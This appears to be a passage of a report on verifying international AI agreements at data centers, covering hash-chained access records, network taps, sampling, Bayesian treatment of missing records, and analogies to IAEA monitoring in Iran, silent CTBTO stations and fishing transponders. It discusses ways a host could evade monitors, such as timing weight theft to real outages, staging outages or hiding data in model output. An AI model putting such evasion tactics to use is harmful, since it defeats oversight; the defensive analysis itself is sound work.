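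Certificate Transparency addresses a similar problem with the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. It records these certificates in public logs, so that a website's owner can discover one they never requested. A dishonest log operator could show a browser a version containing a false certificate and show the website's owner a version without it. Each log therefore regularly signs its current size and a single hash that covers all its entries. Programs called *monitors* collect these signed hashes and check that each new version extends the old one. If monitors compare their hashes, they can discover that a log has given them different histories.

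The logs compute that single hash with a *Merkle tree*. They hash each entry, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until only one hash is left. A log can then prove that a later version still contains everything in an earlier one by supplying only a few hashes from inside the tree. For the invented site's 10.5 million records a year, about 25 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 800 bytes in total, would be enough.

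The developer's and the government's collectors can make the same comparison every minute, over a connection that does not pass through the host. If their signed hashes for the same record number differ, someone has signed two histories. Packet loss cannot cause this, but a source that restarted from an old backup and reused its record numbers could.

The two collectors can compare their records only if both follow one chain. If the source numbers the developer's records and the government's records separately, the collectors have nothing to compare. The source could instead build a single chain from the hashes of all records, and send each collector every hash but only the text of the records meant for it.

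Hashes can still reveal short, predictable records, because a collector can hash every plausible version and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues found that if each hash covered only one token of a model's output, the supervisor could identify the token by trying about 200,000 possibilities. An access record with a known format and a short list of accounts would also be easy to guess. Adding a long random value to each record before hashing it prevents this guessing.

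A host that shows both collectors the same false history will pass the comparison. The comparison also doesn't help if one organization runs both collectors, since an intruder or a dishonest employee there could change both.

### Taps, cameras and inspectors

Recent proposals for monitoring AI data centers go further than access records. A *network tap* copies the traffic passing through a cable. Cankaya and colleagues describe a tap that hashes all traffic between an AI cluster and the outside world and sends only the hashes to the supervisor. An optical splitter, which divides the light in a glass fiber, gives the host a copy of the outgoing signal. The host can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving, which should ease its worry about customers' secrets.

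A tap would also help with events that are never recorded. If someone changes the software on server 14 so that it does not record the request for the weights, and then sends the file over the network, the tap still hashes a terabyte of traffic. The host must later produce the data behind those hashes or fail the challenge. But the tap does not detect someone carrying a disk out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues also estimate that a host could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a model's ordinary output. In a cluster of 200,000 chips at full use, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a terabyte in under three days. This worst case assumes that the thief controls all the outputs.

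The supervisor would check only a random sample of the hashes. Cankaya gives the chance of finding at least one violation as

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where *p* is the share of entries that break the rules and *n* is the number of checks. If 1 percent break them, 300 checks find one with 95 percent probability. That works for sustained misuse but not for a single theft. If one record in a day's 28,800 reports the loading of the weights, 300 checks have about a 1 percent chance of including it. At the invented site the supervisor should simply ask for all the records, because they are so small.

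All of this depends on people and cameras at the site. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of who enters, which devices they touch, the tap cables and the outer perimeter, along with random inspections of the optical parts. Baker and colleagues suggest supplementing stronger methods with tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. The host's staff would accompany the inspectors. Recordings that stay on site are also a retained copy, and the host can withhold them, as Iran did with recordings from nuclear inspectors' cameras.

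Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. They expect most other verification methods to need years of research first. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic and considers verification in data centers possible within a few years, given serious effort and purpose-built hardware.

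None of these proposals describes a complete system that anyone has built and tested. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". Cankaya and colleagues simulated their design in Python at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. They say the setup still needs testing in practice. Some of the parts are in everyday use elsewhere. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Frankfurt stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 commercial devices to tap and timestamp its network traffic, but those devices did not have to withstand a hostile state that owned the building.

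Cankaya's open questions include where to put the supervisor's equipment, how to secure the link that carries the hashes abroad, and whether a stand-in for the supervisor could sit near or inside the host's facility. The taps might also sign a running hash of everything they have committed to, which would let the supervisor detect commitments that the host dropped in transit.

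## Missing records as evidence

Second links and retained copies rule out some causes of a gap, but the supervisor often still has to make a judgment. For example, the host might blame ten missing records on a router that nobody outside the building can inspect.

The case for counting the gap against the host rests on two premises. An honest host delivers nearly everything, and a cheating host gains by suppressing records. If both are true, gaps occur more often when a host is cheating than when it is honest, so a gap makes cheating more probable. (Cheating here means breaking the agreement about the weights or the chips, for example by copying the weights.)

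Equipment failures, accidents and attacks can interrupt an honest host's records too. Routers break, ships drag anchors across cables, and in 2026 drones hit data centers in the Gulf. Most failures, however, delay records without destroying them. If the source keeps each record until the collector acknowledges it, and the retained copy survives, an honest host can fill nearly every gap within days. It is therefore much safer to count a record against the host if it never arrives than if it arrives late.

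A competent thief also probably doesn't need to suppress any records. Someone who unplugs server 14, or copies a backup disk in another room, prevents the event from being recorded at all. Thieves also have a reason to avoid causing gaps, because gaps attract attention. This weakens the argument that missing records are evidence of cheating, but the argument still holds if cheats cause gaps more often than honest hosts do.

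Even if a gap in the records makes cheating more probable, cheating may still be improbable. If very few hosts cheat, most gaps come from honest ones. How much this weakens the conclusion depends on how common cheating is and how often honest and cheating hosts each leave gaps.

### Bayes' rule for a gap

Bayes' rule gives the probability of cheating after an observation from three inputs. The *prior* is the probability of cheating before the observation. The other two are the probability of seeing a gap if the host is cheating and the probability of seeing one if it is honest. Dividing the former by the latter gives the *likelihood ratio*, and the rule is then

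odds of cheating after the gap = odds before × likelihood ratio.

At the invented site, a gap in the records counts as long if it lasts at least 13 minutes, the time it takes to copy the weights. Suppose the prior chance that the host cheats in a given month is 1 percent, that cheating causes a long gap 60 percent of the time, and that honest sites have long gaps in 5 percent of months. The likelihood ratio for a long gap is then 60 ÷ 5 = 12, so seeing one raises the odds that the host cheated that month from 1:99 to 12:99, a probability of about 11 percent.

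For example, over 1,000 months, the host cheats in ten, and six of those ten have a long gap in the records. About 50 of the 990 honest months also have one. The supervisor therefore sees a long gap in about 56 months, and the host cheated in six of them.

If honest sites have long gaps in only 0.5 percent of months, the 990 honest months produce about five gaps instead of 50. The likelihood ratio is then 120, and the probability of cheating after a gap is about 55 percent. The host behaves the same way in both cases, so a gap is stronger evidence here only because the link is more reliable.

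The 1 percent prior is a guess, and the host's government would no doubt guess lower.

| Prior chance of cheating in the month | After a gap, if 5% of honest months have one | After a gap, if 0.5% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1.2 percent | 11 percent |
| 1 percent | 11 percent | 55 percent |
| 10 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent |

People with different priors will still agree on the direction of the change. In *Good News and Bad News*, an economics paper on how to read evidence from interested parties, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version of this. One observation is more favorable than another for every prior exactly when the ratio of the first's likelihood to the second's is higher under the better of any two hypotheses. So the supervisor and the host can disagree about the host's character and still agree that a gap counts against the host, provided they agree on the two gap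 rates.

The 60 percent figure is just as uncertain. If most cheats use quiet methods and only 10 percent cause a long gap, the probability of cheating after a gap is 17 percent on the good link and 2 percent on the bad one, which makes a gap on the bad link nearly worthless as evidence.

### What an unbroken month shows

In four of the same 1,000 months, the host cheats without causing a long gap. On the bad link, about 940 honest months also have no long gap, so after a month without one, the probability of cheating falls from 1 percent to about 0.42 percent. On the good link, it falls to about 0.40 percent.

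Better links therefore barely change how much reassurance an unbroken month gives. That depends on the share of cheats that leave no gap. If 90 percent leave none, an unbroken month lowers the probability of cheating only to about 0.9 percent. To get more reassurance, the supervisor has to block the methods that leave no gap, for instance by encrypting the weights on every disk.

A year without a long gap in the records only lowers the chance of at least one cheat that year from about 11 percent to about 5 percent. These figures assume that the chance of a cheat is 1 percent each month, that the months are independent, and that 60 percent of cheats cause a long gap.

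### How often Gulf links and data centers fail innocently

A gap in the records is stronger evidence of wrongdoing if honest sites rarely have gaps. For the Gulf, the public evidence on how often they do consists mostly of individual incidents.

On 6 September 2025, several internet cables in the Red Sea broke. Cloudflare's *Online outages* (2025), a quarterly review by a network company that tracks internet traffic worldwide, reports the effects on the UAE's two national carriers, Etisalat and du. Traffic on Etisalat dropped by as much as 28 percent over eleven hours. On du, median bandwidth fell from 25 to 9.8 megabits per second, and median delay rose from 30 to just over 60 milliseconds. Microsoft kept its cloud traffic flowing by rerouting it but warned of delays, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet* (2025).

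An access stream would hardly have noticed. The reduced bandwidth on du was still about 600 times what the invented site's padded stream needs, and an extra 30 milliseconds does not matter with a 60-second deadline. A UAE host that blamed those cuts for a missing hour of records would have to explain why its own line went silent when the national networks only slowed down. (It might have a good answer, such as a private line on one of the broken cables.)

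The supervisor would also have had to judge the host before anyone knew the cause. The day after the cuts, the Los Angeles Times' *Undersea cables cut in the Red Sea, disrupting internet access in Asia* (2025) reported that the cause was unclear and that the UAE government had not acknowledged the disruption. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, soon said the cause was most likely an accident, perhaps a dragged anchor, according to ThaiCERT's *Experts Say Red Sea Undersea Internet Cable Cut Likely an “Accident”* (2025). Early reports also wrongly placed the damage near Jeddah, when it was in Yemeni waters.

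Cable accidents are routine. The committee counts 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide and attributes 70 to 80 percent of them to accidental human activity (Maccioni, *The Hormuz digital chokepoint*, 2026). The Gulf is particularly vulnerable because its cables run close together. *Why Network Engineers Are Worried About the Strait of Hormuz Crisis* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that five cables cross the strait along one seabed path, and that fighting has kept repair ships away from a faulty cable in the Red Sea. However, a total outage in the UAE is unlikely because several cables land at Fujairah, outside the strait, and the country also has land links to its neighbors (Varghese, *Iran war*).

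The known damage from the 2026 war was to buildings, and the undersea cables were still intact as of late April. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS divides each region into *availability zones*, groups of data centers with separate power and networks, so that the region can keep running if it loses one zone. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that the strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones. Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again on 23 March, according to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), and the loss of another zone in April made the whole region unavailable.

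In mid-September AWS announced that it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of the UAE zones, and Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, described the data loss as permanent. AWS had already tried every option for recovering the data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. An honest host can therefore have neither a live stream nor a retained copy.

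These incidents give a crude estimate of how often long outages begin. AWS's three UAE zones add up to 36 zone-months in the year to September 2026. The March strikes alone put two of those zones out of action, so long outages began in at least 5 or 6 percent of zone-months. That is close to the pessimistic figure in the example, but it comes from a single attack and averages across zones with very different outcomes. A site in a struck zone sent no records for months, while a site elsewhere may have had no long outage that year.

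The supervisor should therefore use the gap rate for that month's circumstances. If a drone is known to have hit the building, an honest host and a cheating host are both certain to have a gap, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of cheating does not change. If the month was quiet and everyone else in the building was online, the ratio may be well above 120.

Operators do not seem to publish availability figures for individual Gulf sites or links. Even if they did, the figures would not give the number the supervisor needs. A link with 99.9 percent availability is down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month, which could be one long gap or 43 gaps of a minute each.

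To be 95 percent confident that long gaps occur in fewer than 0.5 percent of months when the host is honest, a supervisor needs about 600 such months in a row without a long gap, because 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That is 50 years at one site, or one year at 50 comparable sites. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5 percent takes 59 months without a long gap. A claim that a link is very reliable therefore has to rest partly on its engineering, such as separate ducts and a battery, and on records from other sites.

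### A host that picks its moment

We have assumed so far that the host causes gaps without regard to what else is happening. A more careful host could wait for a real outage and copy the weights while the line is down.

Suppose real outages occur in 5 percent of months, and the host steals in 1 percent of months, but only during an outage. One in five outages then hides a theft, so after an outage the supervisor should put the chance of cheating at 20 percent, compared with 11 percent for a host that doesn't wait for an outage. Waiting helps the host only because it can then show a genuine fault report, which will satisfy a supervisor who asks only for proof that the outage was real.

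Reliable links also help here. If real outages occur in 0.5 percent of months, the host gets about one opportunity every 17 years.

The supervisor can also check whether the gap matches the outage. If the carrier restored service at 17:00 and the host's other traffic resumed at 17:05, but the stream stayed silent until 18:00, the outage does not explain the last 55 minutes of the gap. More importantly, an outage can explain why records arrive late, but not why they never arrive.

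Measurements from outside may not settle what caused an outage. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) compares two collapses of internet traffic in Tanzania that looked nearly identical in the data. The government ordered the first, in October 2025, around an election, and a power failure caused the second, in June 2026. In July 2025, an Angolan carrier blamed road works for an outage that coincided with protests, but local organizations suspected a government shutdown. Cloudflare found that the affected networks all depended on the same upstream provider. This supported the carrier's account but did not prove it.

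Governments sometimes shut down the internet for reasons unrelated to hiding anything from the supervisor. Iraq does so for about 90 minutes at a time to stop students cheating in exams, and Sudan does so for three and a half hours. A gap in the records during an exam shutdown is therefore weak evidence that the weights were copied. But the shutdown is also an excellent opportunity to copy them, because the timetable is fairly predictable and 90 minutes is enough to copy a terabyte more than six times.

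A patient host could make its link unreliable on purpose. If it stages harmless outages until long gaps appear in 30 percent of months, the likelihood ratio falls to 2, and a gap raises the probability of cheating only from 1 to 2 percent. As with the maximum silence for heartbeats, an agreement could set the highest acceptable rate of long gaps in advance and make the host responsible for staying below it, whatever causes the gaps.

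The host can instead keep every loss small. If it drops one record a day, it removes 30 of the 864,000 records in a month. Each loss looks like ordinary network trouble, so the supervisor has to look at the losses together.

### Data missing not at random

Statisticians have dealt with a version of this problem since Donald Rubin's paper *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). For example, people with high incomes may be less willing to report their income in a survey, which would make the average reported income too low. Before Rubin, researchers commonly assumed that data were missing entirely by chance, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018).

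Rubin's central idea was to ask what the pattern of losses depends on. Let *y* be the complete set of records, including the missing ones, and let *m* be the pattern of which records are missing. The data are *missing at random* if

P(m | y) = P(m | y′)

whenever *y* and *y′* agree on all the records that arrived. In words, the chance of this pattern of losses does not depend on what the missing records contain. If it does depend on that, the data are *missing not at random*. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024) gives both definitions in essentially this form.

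Suppose record 304,950 is missing. It might be the record of a request to load the weights or of a request to read a manual. The loss is random if a router failed at 14:07:30, since the failure was equally likely to lose either one, but not if the host's gateway was dropping records of requests to load the weights.

"At random" is a confusing name, because the losses may follow a strong pattern. If the network loses more records on busy afternoons, the losses can still count as random in Rubin's sense, provided the collector can tell the time of each missing record from the records before and after it. The supervisor can then estimate what the missing records contained from the records delivered in the same hours. If the losses are not at random, that estimate may be badly wrong. For example, if a host drops the record of every request to load the weights, the supervisor would estimate that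 none of the missing records were of such requests.

The delivered records cannot show which case applies. If 28,790 harmless records arrive in a day and ten are missing, a faulty router may have lost ten more harmless records, or the host may have dropped the day's only ten requests for the weights. The collector would receive the same records either way. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) describes the general result that, under mild conditions, exactly one account in which data are missing at random fits everything observed. A host accused of selective dropping can therefore offer an innocent explanation that matches the delivered records.

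*What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) explains that, under Rubin's original definition, a data set with nothing missing always counts as missing at random. An unbroken month of records would therefore qualify even if the host's gateway had instructions all month to drop any request for the weights, as long as nobody made one. Other statisticians use a stricter definition that covers every data set that could have occurred, and a gateway with those instructions would fail it. The supervisor cares about the gateway's instructions but can observe only what happened that month.

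Rubin recommended modeling the process that makes data go missing. For a supervisor, this means using information that did not come through the stream, such as carrier fault reports, badge logs from a separate system, and retained copies.

### Tests for deliberate gaps

If the supervisor knows from an outside source when sensitive events happened, it can test whether gaps in the records coincide with them. Suppose it has a separate list of times when technicians worked on the servers that hold the weights, and these times add up to 5 percent of the quarter. Suppose also that three of the quarter's six gaps fall within those times. If gaps have nothing to do with the work, each has a 5 percent chance of falling within those times, and the chance that three or more of the six would do so is about one in 450.

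However, maintenance also causes outages. Technicians work mostly during the day, and they sometimes pull out the wrong cable. If all six gaps fell in working hours, and the sensitive times make up 20 percent of those hours, the chance of three or more coincidences is about one in ten, which is not unusual. A fair test compares maintenance on the weight servers with similar maintenance elsewhere in the building. As with the rule for badge entries, the supervisor has to write the list of sensitive events beforehand.

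A *loss budget* limits total losses over a long period, which makes it effective against a host that spreads its losses out over time. Suppose an honest site permanently loses an average of two records a month, with each loss independent of the others. The supervisor could set a limit of seven a month, or 40 a year.

| Average permanent losses per month | Chance of exceeding 7 in a given month | Chance of exceeding 40 in a year |
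|---|---|---|
| 2 (honest) | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 3 (host drops one) | 1.2 percent | 22 percent |
| 5 (host drops three) | 13 percent | 99.6 percent |

A host that drops three extra records a month will usually pass in any one month but will almost never pass over a full year. Since real losses come in bursts, as the lost heartbeats between Lausanne and Japan did, the budget should count separate incidents as well as records. Otherwise one bad router could use up the whole budget.

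A budget does not protect against a theft that requires only one missing record, because one record fits easily within an allowance of 40. The supervisor should therefore still investigate each permanent loss. The budget only determines when losses count against the host without further proof.

The supervisor can also compare lost records with delivered ones. Suppose 2 percent of delivered records concern the weights. The collector is missing 50 records, which the host later supplies from the retained copy, and six of them concern the weights. If each record was equally likely to be lost, the expected number is one, and the chance of six or more is about one in 2,000. The cause may again be innocent. If loading the weights overloads the network, records of loading will go missing more often than others.

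This comparison requires the missing records, and a cheating host will not hand over the ones that incriminate it. The host may supply 44 of the 50 and claim that a bad disk destroyed the rest. If the storage system separately reported each transfer of the weights, the supervisor can check whether the six missing records fall at those times. Otherwise, the contents of those records remain unknown, and the supervisor must decide what to infer from the host's failure to produce them.

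### When the host will not produce the record

In Milgrom's *persuasion game*, a model from economics, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each one but cannot lie about it, because the buyer can check. A host is in a similar position once a signed record's hash has left the data center, because the host can withhold the record but cannot replace it with a more favorable one.

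Milgrom showed that if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can detect whenever the salesman withholds information, the buyer should assume that the withheld information is very unfavorable. The salesman's best response is then to reveal everything. Sanford Grossman independently reached the same conclusion in 1981.

Economists call this step-by-step reasoning *unraveling*. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of record, which would lead a supervisor who saw them to put the chance of cheating at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 percent. If the host withholds its record and the supervisor assumes the average, the supervisor's estimate is 45 percent. A host whose record would bring the estimate to 40 percent or less does better by disclosing it, so only the kinds from 50 to 90 percent remain hidden. Their average is 70, which gives hosts at 50 and 60 a reason to disclose. The average of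 the rest is 80, so the host at 70 discloses too, and then the host at 80. Only a host with the worst record has no reason to disclose, so the supervisor is right to assume that a missing record is the worst kind.

All of this requires the supervisor to know that the host has the record. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. In his model, the manager may have no information, and outsiders cannot tell whether he does. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds a common theme in this line of work, which is that unraveling fails when the sender may lack evidence and cannot prove that it lacks it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes the result among sellers, where those with bad enough news say nothing and look the same as sellers who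 have no news.

Storing a hash of a record abroad does not show whether a host that claims to have lost the record had a disk failure or is withholding it.

Suppose a gap on the bad link has already raised the probability of cheating to 11 percent, and the supervisor asks for the retained copy. Suppose also that a cheating host never produces it. If honest hosts fail to produce it 2 percent of the time, then by Bayes' rule a failure multiplies the odds of cheating by 50 and raises the probability to 86 percent. If honest hosts fail 20 percent of the time, perhaps because the site is in a war zone, the probability rises only to 38 percent. Reliable storage therefore makes a refusal stronger evidence of cheating, just as reliable links make a gap stronger evidence.

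This multiplication also requires the two failures to be independent. A drone strike that cuts the line may also destroy the disk. If the strike hit the room where the disk was, the missing copy adds nothing to the evidence from the gap. If a fire destroyed the disk but left the servers in the next rack unharmed, the supervisor has reason to inspect that rack.

A host may also choose not to have the record, for example by buying cheap disks and skipping the backups, and later claim truthfully that the copy is gone. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies a sender who secretly decides how much to learn before deciding what to disclose. If the sender could have obtained proof that would improve the receiver's opinion, the receiver still assumes the worst about whatever the sender leaves out. By analogy, a host that could cheaply have kept a second copy, and knew it would need one to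 clear itself, has a weak excuse for not having it. This reasoning doesn't apply to an honest operator that kept copies in two buildings and lost both to drones.

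## How nuclear monitoring, fisheries control and courts treat missing data

Nuclear inspectors have faced a real case of a host losing its records in an attack. After Israeli and US strikes hit Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the inspectors had to decide what Iran was still required to give them. They had already spent four years arguing with Iran over camera recordings that it kept but would not release.

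### Iran's camera recordings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors count the material at a site, then use cameras, seals and instruments to confirm that nobody has moved it since. They call this unbroken record *continuity of knowledge*. Inspectors can rely on an earlier count to describe the current stock only while the record remains unbroken.

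The 2015 nuclear deal allowed the IAEA additional monitoring in Iran, including cameras in workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran stopped honoring that part of the deal in February 2021. According to the IAEA (2022), Iran let the agency's cameras keep running and let inspectors service them every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. Iran controlled whether the data left the country. The IAEA hoped to recover continuity of knowledge later, if Iran returned to the deal.

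In June 2021 an apparent attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the agency's equipment at a workshop in Karaj. Inspectors examined the four cameras that September. One was in pieces, and BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that its recording unit and storage medium were missing. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, wrote that he could not recover continuity of knowledge for the workshop. According to Business Recorder, he still doubted months later that the footage was missing. Dye's model of a manager who may or may not have information fits this case because Grossi could not tell whether the recording had been destroyed or withheld. Iran allowed new cameras at Karaj in December 2021, but the agency could not be certain that nobody had made parts there in the meantime.

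On 8 June 2022, the IAEA's board passed a resolution against Iran over unexplained uranium at three undeclared locations. The same day, Iran asked the agency to remove its monitoring equipment. Between 9 and 11 June, agency staff removed 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow monitor, and stored them in Iran under the agency's seals (IAEA 2022). News reports often say that Iran removed the cameras itself. Grossi warned that after three or four weeks the gap in monitoring would be a "fatal blow" to reviving the nuclear deal, the Arms Control Association reported.

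The monitoring record now had two kinds of gap. For the 472 days from 21 February 2021 to 8 June 2022, recordings existed (apart from those lost at Karaj), but the inspectors had not seen them. After that, there were no recordings. In September 2022, The Jewish Press (2022) quoted Grossi as saying that the agency would have to establish whether the stored data were complete and accurate, and that "even then, considerable challenges would remain" in confirming Iran's declared stocks of centrifuges and heavy water. Because of the loss at Karaj, the agency had already ruled out recovering full continuity of knowledge about the centrifuges.

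A host can withhold a retained copy in the same way. The comparison is less apt on timing, because copying the weights takes only minutes. Making centrifuges takes a workshop, materials and many days, so inspectors can put an upper limit on what Iran could have produced during a gap of a few weeks.

### Iran after the strikes of 2025

The strikes interrupted the more basic monitoring required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iran must account for its nuclear material whatever happens to the 2015 deal. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Grossi said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that it did not mean Iran had one. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the declared material at the affected sites, according to the Los Angeles Times'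 *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* (2025).

After an event such as an attack or an earthquake, Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to send a special report on where its nuclear material is and what condition it is in. Iran did not send one, and wrote that any cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council. It did admit inspectors to several undamaged sites after an agreement reached in Cairo in September 2025. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* reported that the United Nations reimposed sanctions later that month and Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement.

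The agency's language became firmer in 2026. By mid-year it described verification as "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice" and the lack of access as a matter of compliance with Iran's safeguards agreement (Financial Express, *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*). In September its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). On 13 November the agency reported that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Inspectors could not locate the highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*).

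The double negative in that finding is deliberate. The agency has not accused Iran of diverting uranium. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the verdict on diversion is *unknown*, while the verdict on Iran's duty to report is *incomplete*. The board could refer Iran to the Security Council for the missing report and the refused access alone, without settling where the uranium is.

Iran says it cannot allow normal inspections under threat of attack. In a joint statement to the agency's board, Iran, China and Russia called normal safeguards "materially impracticable", according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*. (Al-Manar is Hezbollah's television channel and sympathetic to Iran.) The agency itself acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation", according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't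 diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. New strikes hit Iranian nuclear sites in 2026, so even a government that had diverted nothing might not want to write down where its uranium is. Iran's silence is therefore weaker evidence of diversion than it would be in peacetime.

But bombing is a better explanation for the loss of cameras than for the absence of a written report more than a year later. Iran authorized all the inspections scheduled for 2026 at its Bushehr power plant, so it can admit inspectors when it wants to.

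Inspectors have no continuity of knowledge to recover at an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. They planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A supervisor would be in a similar position if a host bought servers that never reported to the source.

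Inspectors could make up for much of the lost monitoring by counting the uranium itself again. If they found 400 of the 440.9 kilograms, Iran would have to explain the other 40.9, some of which might lie under rubble. Inspectors can likewise check chips' serial numbers after an outage to see which chips are missing. Counting can't reveal whether someone copied model weights, because the original file is still there, so only the records can restore continuity of knowledge.

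### Russian radiation stations after the Nyonoksa explosion

On 8 August 2019 an engine exploded during a missile test near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killing at least five people and briefly raising radiation levels nearby. Russia hosts several stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and send the results to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, as part of its worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) pointed out that Russia's Defense Ministry, which conducted the failed test, also operates the Russian stations.

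Two days after the explosion, the stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped transmitting. *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (Gordon, 2019) reports that they were the nearest to the accident and that the organization contacted their operators immediately. Two Siberian stations, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August, according to The Moscow Times (2019). DW named a fifth silent station, Peleduy, though most reports counted four.

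Lassina Zerbo, who headed the CTBTO, said that the neighboring stations had "technical problems". The Russian authorities referred vaguely to network trouble, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019). But Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who works with the organization, told DW that the silent stations were the ones in the path of air from the accident, which could mean that someone had switched them off. The American arms control expert Daryl Kimball thought Russia probably wanted to hide technical details of the missile's engine. Russia had already admitted the explosion, but a detailed analysis of the particles might have shown what kind of reactor or fuel was on board.

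If seven stations were each out of order 5 percent of the time and failed independently, at least four would be out together about one day in 5,200. Independent breakdowns are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the Russian authorities were not claiming that. A single network fault or a single order could have silenced several stations. The stations' locations don't show which it was. Zerbo had published a simulation of where the wind would carry the particles, and Bilibino, in the far east, lay outside the map.

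The data that arrived later are better evidence. On 20 August Zerbo announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and were sending the missing data. The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) reported that day that at least one station was transmitting. A network fault would delay data without destroying them, so the late delivery fits the Russian explanation for those two stations. It gives no evidence about Dubna and Kirov, the stations that mattered most, because the organization did not comment on them that day. Late delivery also gave the operators up to a week to examine the measurements before anyone in Vienna did.

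The CTBTO never publicly accused Russia of tampering, and the missing data was only a reason to ask questions. The CTBTO could not send inspectors to demand an explanation because the test-ban treaty has not entered into force, and a missile accident is not a nuclear test anyway.

In a host-run data center, as at those stations, the party under suspicion operates the sensors and can blame a single technical fault for all the outages. But others could investigate Nyonoksa without Russia's stations. By 26 August, a running log kept at the University of Vienna (2019) listed isotope findings that pointed to a reactor accident. Radioactive particles drift, so one of the network's many stations in other countries may detect them. A stolen copy of a model leaves no such trace, so if a host stops its own sensors from reporting, the supervisor may have no other evidence.

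### Fishing vessels that switch off their transponders

Fisheries researchers have far more gaps to study than nuclear inspectors do. Many fishing vessels carry an AIS transponder, which broadcasts their identity and position to prevent collisions. Satellites also receive these signals, so outsiders can use them to track fishing. Crews can switch the transponder off, but signals also get lost for innocent reasons, such as interference in crowded waters or too few satellites overhead.

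Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to separate deliberate gaps from technical ones in more than 3.7 billion messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019. They first excluded gaps they could not classify: those within 50 nautical miles of shore, those in areas where satellites usually received ten or fewer positions a day from a vessel, and those shorter than 12 hours. They classified a remaining gap as suspected disabling if satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before the gap began.

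They chose this rule by testing many versions on labeled gaps from another satellite company, using a score that penalizes false accusations more heavily than misses. The final version wrongly flagged 3.72 percent of technical gaps, and 86 percent of the gaps it flagged were deliberate. Its score of 0.739 implies that it caught only about half of the deliberate gaps in the test.

Welch and colleagues found 55,368 suspected disabling events. If the same 86 percent applied at sea, about 7,750 of them would be technical gaps, or more if deliberate gaps are rarer at sea than in the test set. The events hid 3.2 percent of the fleet's time if at most two weeks of each gap are counted, and 6.0 percent, or more than 4.9 million hours, if every gap is counted in full.

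Even a correct classification does not show that anyone broke the law. Vessels often went silent near refrigerated cargo ships that might have been taking their catch, and near the edges of foreign waters. The *Oyang 77* switched off its transponder nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing there illegally. But crews also hide from pirates and competitors. One of the hot spots came from US trawlers off Alaska, which were probably hiding good fishing grounds from other boats. The US government was still tracking them through a separate system that they are not allowed to switch off. The rules on using AIS also vary so much between countries and regions that Welch and colleagues often could not tell whether switching it off was itself illegal.

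One vessel turned off its own transponder but left on a second one attached to its fishing gear. Signals from the second transponder revealed that the vessel had met a cargo ship. Both vessels had permission to transfer the catch, so the gap in the first transponder's record had an innocent explanation.

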